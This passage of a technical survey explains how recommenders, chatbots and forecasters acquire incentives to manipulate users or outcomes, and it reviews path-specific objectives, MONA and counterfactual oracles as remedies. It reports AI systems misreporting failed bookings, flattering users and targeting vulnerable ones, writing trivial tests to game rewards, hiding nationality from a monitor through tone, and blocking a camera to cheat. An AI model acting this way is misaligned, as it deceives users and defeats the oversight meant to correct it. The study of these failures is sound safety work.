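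In this simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the service become different from one another, so a good recommendation in one may be a bad one in the next. The method assumes that the environments are interchangeable, but groups of users stop being interchangeable once recommenders start changing them. Farquhar and colleagues later reran the simulation with a recommender trained in a model where preferences stay fixed.

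### Comparing the recommender with one trained where nobody changes

The unit tests show whether a training method tends to reveal the incentive, but an auditor also needs to know whether a particular recommender has learned to act on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define a test for this. Let π be the policy that the recommender learned, and π′ the policy that the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The recommender exploits what they call user tampering if, for at least one state *s*,

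$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s).$$

The state is the information the recommender acts on, such as the user's recent clicks. The comparison repeats the entire learning process, so it covers an outer selection loop as well as the training inside it. It is meant to show what the recommender has learned to exploit, which drift alone cannot show because users drift in both versions of the news service by Krueger and colleagues.

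Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user thirty political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for the other two. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research into polarisation on social media but simplified it heavily.

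The recommender was trained with Q-learning that took later rewards into account, so nothing hid the incentive to influence users. For left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the posts to find out what they liked. It then showed mostly right-wing posts until about halfway through, and left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and did not try this on centrists, whom it had no means of polarising. Left-wing users click on right-wing posts one time in ten, so there would be no reason to show them those posts for a quarter of the session if posts didn't change users.

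The manipulation gained very little, since a simple rule that tried sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one earned a similar number of clicks. Repeated training still led to the manipulative policy. A company therefore cannot assume that its recommender will not manipulate users just because a strategy without manipulation would do about as well.

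The definition can also count harmless behaviour as tampering. Suppose that a user in the cats and pandas example has just clicked on a panda that a myopic recommender showed at random. In the world where tastes change, this user will certainly click on another panda, so the recommender shows one. Where tastes stay fixed, the chance is still 40%, so it shows a cat. The recommender fails the test because the policies differ, even though it only followed a change in taste and never planned one. Randomness in training can also make the policies differ, so an auditor would have to compare many runs. The comparison has to take place in a simulator, because no company can recruit users whom recommendations never affect, and the results are only as reliable as the simulated users are realistic.

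Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest building recommenders from several parts, some representing users and others representing groups such as content creators. Only the parts that do not represent users would learn from long-term rewards, so the part that optimizes for clicks would stay short-sighted. But if the company compared versions of the whole system by how much people used each one, that comparison would be the kind of outer loop that led short-sighted learners to act on the hidden incentive in the unit tests.

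### Outer loops in the training of chatbots

Companies do compare versions in this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning rated individual responses and made highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI often tested many small changes to this training separately, then combined them into a candidate model. It gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared it with the existing model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between responses, and patterns of use. The reinforcement learning is an inner loop, and choosing which candidate to release is an outer loop.

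Through this process, OpenAI released a model in April 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' responses and began withdrawing it within days.

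The episode shows that an outer loop exists and can override people's doubts, but not that the loop uncovered a hidden incentive. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up straight away, so the added reward already favoured it within a single response. In the trial, OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of approval and did not correct the error. Selection through OpenAI's releases is also much weaker than selection in the unit tests, because OpenAI had by then released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and people made the final decision each time. Patterns of use could still reveal an incentive that ratings of single responses miss, because they can show whether people come back. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave these patterns in its decision.

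Days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible response, since people may enjoy flattery at the time and regret it later. But a longer horizon also rewards the model for any change in users that makes them easier to satisfy, and a myopic design is supposed to hide that incentive. OpenAI would need another protection against it, such as a way to tell whether satisfaction comes from good help or from dependence.

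A short horizon offers little protection if manipulation increases reward within it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, with a reward that covered only one or two turns of conversation. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest model, selected the best and worst by the users' ratings, and trained the model on those. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training.

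Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, since users could not see the error and gave worse ratings if they heard about it. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. Users who went ahead had a good experience in this setting and gave higher ratings later in the same conversation, so the model increased its reward within two turns by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, but it shows that a myopic design has to end its horizon before the effects of influence arrive, which may take only minutes in a conversation.

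The model could also limit its manipulation to susceptible users. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible. Context swapping would not prevent this, because the model can identify a susceptible user and collect the reward within one conversation.

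Such targeting is hard to detect with general tests. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

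Williams and colleagues expected longer horizons to make manipulation worse, as the work by Krueger and colleagues suggests. They tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was so unstable that they blamed their method and did not conclude that long horizons are safe. Their experiments also leave out the effect of one version of the model on the users the next version meets, which matters for short-sighted learners, because each simulated conversation started from a description written in advance. If a company repeatedly retrains a chatbot on feedback from the same people, and one version makes them more dependent on praise, the next version will learn from the ratings they give.

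## Agents trained in a model where people's preferences cannot be moved

A myopic recommender ignores all later effects of the articles it recommends, including those its designers want. For example, it gets no credit for starting a reader on a good series, because clicks on later instalments come after its horizon ends. Farquhar and colleagues instead propose an agent that plans ahead and counts later rewards, but leaves out whatever it would gain by changing a protected variable, such as a reader's preferences.

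### Delicate and stable parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning that designers find it hard to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are subtle because there may be no acceptable ranking of them. Other parts of the world can be subtle for different reasons. An agent that alters the program that computes its reward may escape the penalty for doing so. Rewarding a trading agent for moving a share price may be illegal. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

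Removing the incentive to influence a delicate variable makes it safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that undirected influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. A website that makes users type a phrase before deleting their work prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. Their method suits variables that can similarly withstand accidents but not deliberate attack. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically while being pushed in many directions.

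### Counting only some of an action's effects

Suppose that a news service wants to protect its readers' mood but is happy for its articles to persuade them to sign up for alerts. In this invented example, next week's clicks depend on both:

| | No alerts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm reader | 5 | 10 |
| Agitated reader | 9 | 18 |

Measured articles leave the reader calm and not signed up for alerts. Live coverage of a political feud agitates the reader and persuades them to sign up. An ordinary recommender therefore predicts 18 clicks from the live coverage and 5 from the measured articles.

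A path-specific objective counts only the effects that travel along permitted causal paths, here the path through alerts. The designer picks a default action, such as measured articles, and runs the model with it to find the reader's mood, which is calm. The designer then runs the model with the live coverage, letting the reader sign up for alerts but keeping the mood calm. The live coverage now scores 10. If a weekly quiz would bring 12 clicks from a reader who stayed calm, the redesigned recommender would choose the quiz, while the ordinary one would still choose the live coverage. Without the quiz, the redesigned recommender would also choose the live coverage and agitate the reader as a side effect.

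Farquhar and colleagues define the objective using path-specific effects, which Judea Pearl introduced in 2001. The objective is the effect on total reward of choosing an action instead of a default action, given the policy the agent expects to follow later. It counts only effects carried along the arrows that remain after the forbidden ones are removed from the causal graph. Where an arrow has been removed, the variable it pointed to responds as if the agent had chosen the default action.

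Their Proposition 1 gives a simpler way to compute this. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the objective equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon),$$

which is the total reward if the agent takes action *a* now and follows π afterwards, while the delicate variables **Z** take the values they would have had after *ā*. For the live coverage, this is the 10 clicks in the example. The path-specific effect is 10 − 5 = 5, because it measures the gain over the default. Subtracting 5 from every option's score doesn't change which option is best.

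### Why the true model and the altered one lead to the same choice

The proof starts from a graph in which each time step has a delicate state, a robust state that the agent may influence, an action and a reward. From the present step onwards, Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows that run from each action and each robust state to the next delicate state. The arrows from the robust states have to be removed because an action could otherwise affect the delicate state indirectly, through the robust state, for example if alerts made readers agitated.

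The altered graph has no path from the agent's action to a later delicate state. It therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on that state, by the graphical test that Everitt and colleagues proved. The test covers only one decision, so Farquhar and colleagues assume a policy for all later decisions and treat them as ordinary variables.

By Pearl's definition, a path-specific effect in the true model equals the total effect in an altered model, where every function that would have used the real delicate state uses the default value instead. Maximising that total effect is the same as maximising ordinary reward in the altered model, because the two differ only by a constant. An agent that optimises the path-specific objective in the true model therefore makes the same choices as an agent that optimises ordinary reward in a world where its actions can't change people's preferences.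 This means a designer can put the inaccuracy in either the objective or the planning model.

### Three ways to fill in the protected variable

The designer still has to decide what values the delicate variables would have taken. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods:

| Method | Value used for the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
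| State baseline | What a rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how it usually changes |
| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | A record of that value, and little natural change |

The paper describes the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as approximations for designers who can't simulate the whole system. The recommender scored on a frozen model of the user's original opinions is an example of the fixed-state method.

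Under any of these methods, the value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing. Suppose a state baseline predicts a reader's mood from how often they visited this week, after seeing the recommended articles. The articles would then affect the visits, which would affect the predicted mood and therefore the score. The recommender would again gain from changing the mood, or at least the prediction of it. The baseline can safely use last week's visits because the present choice cannot change them. Farquhar and colleagues add that the value should not depend on the agent's current policy, because if it did, the usual proofs that training will settle on a good policy would no longer apply.

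At the extreme, a designer could fill in the values that the agent's real actions would produce, which would restore the ordinary objective and its incentive.

### Why experiments cannot supply the missing values

A designer may be able to estimate the path-specific objective for effects over one step by showing different articles to different readers, but this generally fails over several steps. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the exact condition for failure, assuming that no hidden factor affects two of the variables. Experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if and only if the action influences some variable *W* along an unblocked path, and *W* influences the outcome along both a blocked path and an unblocked one.

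Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and it also leads patients to take antibiotics, which affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. We would need to know whether each patient would get pneumonia with AZT and whether they would without it, but no trial can observe both.

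The same problem arises in the news example if alerts themselves agitate readers. Suppose that half of all readers would sign up after live coverage, that half would sign up after measured articles, and, for simplicity, that a reader's mood in the following week depends only on whether they receive alerts. The score for live coverage then depends on whether each reader would sign up after live coverage, which determines whether their clicks double, and on whether they would sign up after measured articles, which determines their mood.

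If the same people sign up after live coverage as after measured articles, half the readers count as agitated with alerts, at 18 clicks, and half as calm without alerts, at 5, for an average of 11.5. If the people who sign up after live coverage are exactly those who would not sign up after measured articles, half count as calm with alerts, at 10 clicks, and half as agitated without them, at 9, for an average of 9.5. An experiment would give the same results under either assumption, because each reader sees only one set of articles.

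A simulator can compute the effect by running the same reader twice with the same random terms, once with each set of articles. The accuracy of the result depends on the simulator's assumptions about how one person would respond to both sets. A poor estimate does not restore the incentive to influence the reader, as long as the filled-in value doesn't depend on the agent's action. But it does make the agent optimise against the wrong model of an uninfluenced reader.

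### Barging someone off a path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that earns reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets the agent there late, and a person blocks the short one. The person's position is the delicate state, which the agent can change by pushing them into a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
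| Take the long path | Reward 1, then the task ends | Reward 1, then the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, then the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues measure what the designers would want with an "oracle" score, which subtracts a penalty of 11 for barging. On this score, the ordinary agent gets 10 − 11 = −1, and an agent that takes the long path gets 1. A designer could put the penalty into the reward here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to specify the penalty.

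The redesigned agent evaluates its options using a model in which the person's position on the path is fixed. In that model, barging doesn't move the person, so barging and then taking the short path earns nothing. The long path earns 1, so the agent takes it.

If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. The model fixes the person's position at the moment the agent chooses, so it places them in the river and gives the short path a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time, and so sometimes barged by mistake. It averaged 1.43 on the ordinary reward and 0.9 on the oracle score, compared with 1 on both for the agent that never acted at random. An agent that always took the long path after an accident would have had a lower oracle score, since it would have caused the harm without getting the benefit.

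Farquhar and colleagues say that this flexibility is often desirable, but it looks worse when the delicate state is somebody's mind. If a recommender accidentally made a reader compulsive, it would have an incentive to use the compulsion but none to help the reader recover, because its objective doesn't reward changing the delicate state in either direction.

### Testing the objective in a simulated news service

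Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, where selection among recommenders had made users' interests change more. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust. The selection process normally scored recommenders on the clicks of users whose preferences had already changed, but in the new version it used filled-in preferences instead.

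The experiments tested all three methods. The fixed state was each type of user's initial preferences. The policy baseline was a simulation of how preferences would have changed if the service had chosen articles at random. The state baseline was an assumption that each type of user came to like its favourite topic slightly more at every step.

Over 100 random seeds, all three methods led to less preference drift than ordinary selection, with similar accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, and no method added more than 15% to the training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it later.

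Preferences still drifted under every method, and some drift occurred even when the service picked articles at random. Users in the simulation come to like whatever they see, and an accurate recommender tends to show them the same topics repeatedly, so it changes their preferences faster even if it gains nothing from the change. Because preferences in the simulation are not stable, removing the incentive to change them did not make them safe.

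The result is good evidence that the altered score works as the theory predicts when the designer knows exactly how users change. It is weaker evidence that the score would work in a real service, which would have to estimate both its users' preferences and what those preferences would have been under other recommendations.

### What the designer still has to know

Farquhar and colleagues admit that stability is hard to establish. One ordinary behaviour that harms a variable is enough to show that it is unstable, but nobody can test every behaviour to show that it is stable. Their example is content that most interests a user because of their current views and also happens to radicalise them. The harm comes through a correlated variable, as in the case of the player and the mace.

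The designer also needs a causal graph and must decide how to divide the world into variables. If the graph leaves out a path from articles to preferences, the objective may not block that path. The designer must also observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard for beliefs. Choosing what to protect is an ethical decision. For example, a service could reasonably want to protect users' loyalty too, in case it turns into dependence.

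Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that path-specific objectives do not prevent feedback loops such as echo chambers and filter bubbles. If manipulation means intentional and covert influence, an agent trained on such an objective is not manipulative, because it does not try to change users' preferences. But a reader whose interests have narrowed after months of similar articles may not care whether the system intended the change.

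### MONA, which removes incentives over later steps

Choosing the right variable to protect would matter less if an agent had no incentive to influence anything beyond its current step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method for removing that incentive, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward for behaviour its designers would not want through two or more steps that work only in combination. For example, an agent might write easy tests for its own code and then write code that passes only those tests.

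In state *s*, a MONA agent learns to choose the action

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right].$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

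Using the same graphical test as before, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that the agent has instrumental control incentives on the state and rewards of its current step, but not on those of later steps. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has these incentives for later steps too. The designer does not need to identify preferences as delicate or model how they change. However, the agent also loses its incentive to bring about good later states, so the overseer has to recognise the actions that lead to them.

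MONA scores the agent as if later consequences were irrelevant, so the inaccuracy, if that is the right word, is in the objective rather than in a claim about the world. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe the recommender scored on a frozen user model as a special case of MONA in which approval replaces the environment's reward entirely.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, even if they left most of the problem uncovered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests. When asked to write a function that sorts a list, it repeated the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did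 better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. The test is somewhat artificial because they prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good at these problems to have much room to improve.

In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best average score from cash flow alone is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries.

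When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, which showed that it was using nationality. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the agent to hide nationality, because it also did so in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

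In the third test, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task once it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The MONA agent with a horizon of one step did not learn to block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. Noisy approval made the intended behaviour harder to learn at short horizons, but even with a lot of noise, an agent with an intermediate horizon did well without cheating.

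MONA might have succeeded only because the agent never tried to block the camera. To test this, the researchers started training from an agent that always cheated. MONA trained it to stop cheating in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that the method removes the reward for cheating, rather than just making the agent less likely to discover how to cheat.

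A fourth environment, a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to collude, but the bidders never colluded consistently, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### When approval depends on what happened

In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on outcomes. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from the agent's summary and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it.

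MONA failed here because the score again included a path that the designer meant to remove. A path-specific objective fails for the same reason if the filled-in preferences depend on the agent's action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe a range of ways to build approval. At the safest end, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. At the other end, overseers let the agent finish the task in the real world and reward it for the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect overseers will often be able to predict an action's usefulness without watching what the agent does next.

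MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step. The coding agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter the person rating its current reply. Single-step hacks are often easier to detect, but designers have to keep each step small enough to judge. MONA also doesn't guarantee that longer hacks won't occur, because an agent might take the first part of one when that part happens to earn immediate reward, and then be able to complete it.

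The method may also reduce performance, because an overseer won't approve a brilliant move that looks like a mistake. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose it for much more capable systems. They do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks they thought developers could usually detect and correct. The proof covers only the training of a single agent, and an outer loop that selected among many MONA agents by total reward could still favour multi-step strategies.

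*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the data released from the grid experiment. In these data, agents cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA, where they behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Because the data come from the original researchers, this confirms what they reported but is not an independent replication.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with simple classifiers that learned to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or cheating. The best such agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval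 would stay safe once the agent became competent.

Heath suggests testing MONA on recommenders next, since they can change users' preferences gradually over many steps. The hard part would be basing approval on what is valuable to a user and not just on what keeps them engaged. To judge that, an overseer would need some view of which preferences are worth serving, and path-specific objectives were meant to let designers avoid making that judgement.

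## Forecasters that treat their forecasts as having no effect

Publishing a forecast can change how people behave. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely. Researchers call a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a shift in the data that follows the release of a predictive model, which makes it a kind of auto-induced distributional shift.

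Some forecasts help cause the outcome they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that predicts trouble for a borrower and charges a higher interest rate, which changes the borrower's finances. Other forecasts help prevent the outcome they predict, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem invalidated economic forecasts altogether. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts a 1954 argument by three economists that a forecast can stay correct after publication if the outcome responds to it continuously, without sudden jumps.

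Ordinary supervised learning applies the no-influence assumption to forecasts of both kinds, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out.

### A bank whose chance of failure depends on the forecast

Suppose that a bank has a 0.3 chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a forecast *p*, the chance becomes

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

A low forecast reassures depositors and a high one frightens them. Only a forecast of 0.5 is still correct after publication, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. We can call such a forecast *self-consistent*, or in mathematical terms, a fixed point.

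Now suppose that the forecaster is a program that minimises its squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the bank fails and *p*² if it survives. For events that forecasts cannot influence, the program does best by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. In the bank example, however, the expected error is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p).$$

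| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The self-consistent forecast has the highest expected error. A program with an accurate model of its influence would report 0 or 1, and either would be wrong by 0.2. It would have no reason to choose the forecast that lowers the bank's chance of failure to 0.2 over the one that raises it to 0.8.

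To see why, we can split the expected error into two parts:

$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1 - f(p)).$$

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. With a forecast of 0.5, the first part is 0, but the outcome is as uncertain as possible, so the second is 0.25. With a forecast of 0, the first part is 0.04 and the second falls to 0.16, for a lower total of 0.20. The program scores better by making the bank's fate more predictable, much as a recommender does by making its users more predictable.

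Training on past records would not directly teach a program to choose forecasts for their influence on outcomes, because changing a forecast cannot change an outcome that has already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways the behaviour could still arise. A program might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might select among programs, as in the population-based training that revealed hidden incentives to short-sighted learners. A program trained only on historical data might also behave differently once its forecasts can influence outcomes.

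### What happens when the program ignores its influence

A program that assumes its forecast has no influence reports 0.3, the bank's chance of failure without a forecast. The assumption hides the incentive to steer depositors, so the program has no reason to choose a number for its effect on them. But the forecast still influences depositors who read it, and the chance of failure rises to 0.38. The published forecast is too low because the program ignores this effect.

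The inaccuracy can be in the program's planning model, or in its training data if the program learned from years in which nobody published forecasts.

Suppose the developers use the program on many similar banks and refit it to the observed failure rate after each round. Its next forecast is 0.38, which raises the chance of failure to 0.43. Later forecasts are 0.43, 0.46 and so on, each closing 40% of the remaining gap to 0.5. The forecasts eventually become accurate because they have raised the failure rate to half of the banks, from three in ten before anyone published a forecast. The same kind of feedback occurs when designers refit a user model to users whom a recommender has already influenced.

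The starting forecast can also determine where refitting ends. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a bank run with three self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the paper's formula, repeated refitting moves any forecast that starts below 0.6 towards 0.1, and any that starts above it towards 0.9. An accident in the first year's data could therefore determine whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues think refitting may still be safer than having a program choose among the three forecasts to improve its score.

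Sometimes refitting never settles. In an example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the program predicts 90%, these patients receive the care and only 20% die. After refitting, the program predicts 20%, the next patients do not receive the care, and 90% die. No forecast is self-consistent, because 20% die if the forecast is above 70% and 90% die otherwise. A program that accounted fully for its influence when minimising its error would predict exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care.

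### Scoring forecasts only when nobody reads them

A designer can remove the motive to steer without giving the program a false model. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle here is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, which they call *erasures*, an automated system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. On all other occasions the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is

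$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity it predicts, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I*_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The reward depends only on cases where the answer is erased, and an erased answer cannot influence anybody. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which for the bank means reporting 0.3.

The program that ignored its influence gave the same number as the oracle, but the oracle's model can accurately describe how depositors would react to each forecast. The no-influence condition is in the oracle's objective, as it is for the recommender scored on users' original opinions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the copy in which nobody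 reads the answer has an arrow to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

Published forecasts give the oracle no feedback, so it keeps reporting 0.3, while refitting takes the other program towards 0.5.

With this protection, the oracle learns only from erased answers, which its users never see. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle has to produce about 100,000 answers to learn from 1,000.

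The forecasts that users see can be wrong because publishing them changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was erased, the company earned a fixed amount. When it was published, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the network learned to predict 6, and publication raised the actual profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once published.

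People sometimes need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. A health ministry deciding whether to act on an epidemic, for example, wants to know how many people will fall ill if nobody does anything. But readers have to know that the forecast assumes this. Nyberg, Carcassi and Cinà (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, give the example of an oncologist whose software predicts that a patient has two months to live. Aggressive treatment may help if the software learned from patients who had little treatment, but palliative care may be kinder if those patients had the heaviest treatment. In the paper's simulations, a single wrong belief about past treatment was enough to make outcomes worse than using no software, even though the doctor otherwise reasoned perfectly.

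The design also limits what people can ask. An automated system must be able to check the answer during an erasure, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate it. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is erased.

People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Suppose a newspaper asks a second oracle about the bank and prints its answer of 0.3. The bank's chance of failure becomes 0.38, so the first oracle would score best by predicting 0.38. The first oracle's answers would then include the effect of a published forecast, which the erasure was meant to exclude.

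*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant of the design in which answers are erased only in the system's planning model. Real users can then read every answer, but the answers depend on how well that model predicts what would happen if no one read them.

### Rewarding forecasts that stay correct after publication

Other researchers have looked for scoring rules that would make a program report the self-consistent forecast even when it has an accurate model of its influence. Standard rules do not do this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast does not have the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is at an extreme. Near a self-consistent forecast, a small change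 in the report barely reduces accuracy but moves the outcome in proportion to the change, so the program can usually improve its expected score by making such a change.

The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, illustrates this. Its penalty for reporting 0 is unlimited if the bank then fails, so a program would avoid the extremes. The program would score best by reporting about 0.165, and publishing that forecast would make the true chance of failure about 0.30. Reporting 0.835, which would make the true chance about 0.70, would score equally well.

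The errors can be substantial even when a forecast has limited influence. In simulations with two outcomes and the squared-error rule, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the error reached its theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. For example, if raising a forecast by ten percentage points raises the true chance by two points, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to ten points.

For questions with two outcomes, they show that a specially designed rule can bring the best forecast as close to self-consistency as desired. The rule does this by penalizing the same mistake much more at some probabilities than at others. To limit the error in the bank example to one percentage point, an exponential rule of this kind would have to penalize a given mistake about 22,000 times as heavily when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A program trained on such a rule might learn very little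 about chances near 1/2. All rules that achieve this accuracy have the same kind of problem, and for three or more outcomes no proper rule can achieve it in general. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest scoring only the gap between the forecast and the chance that results from it. In the bank example, this means keeping (*p* − *f*(*p*))² and dropping the part of the error that measures uncertainty, so a forecast of 0.5 scores best. One outcome is not enough to estimate this gap, but two are enough if they come from independent banks covered by the same forecast. If the outcomes are *y*₁ and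 *y*₂, the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) equals the squared gap on average. When several forecasts are self-consistent, they all get the same score, so someone still has to choose among them.

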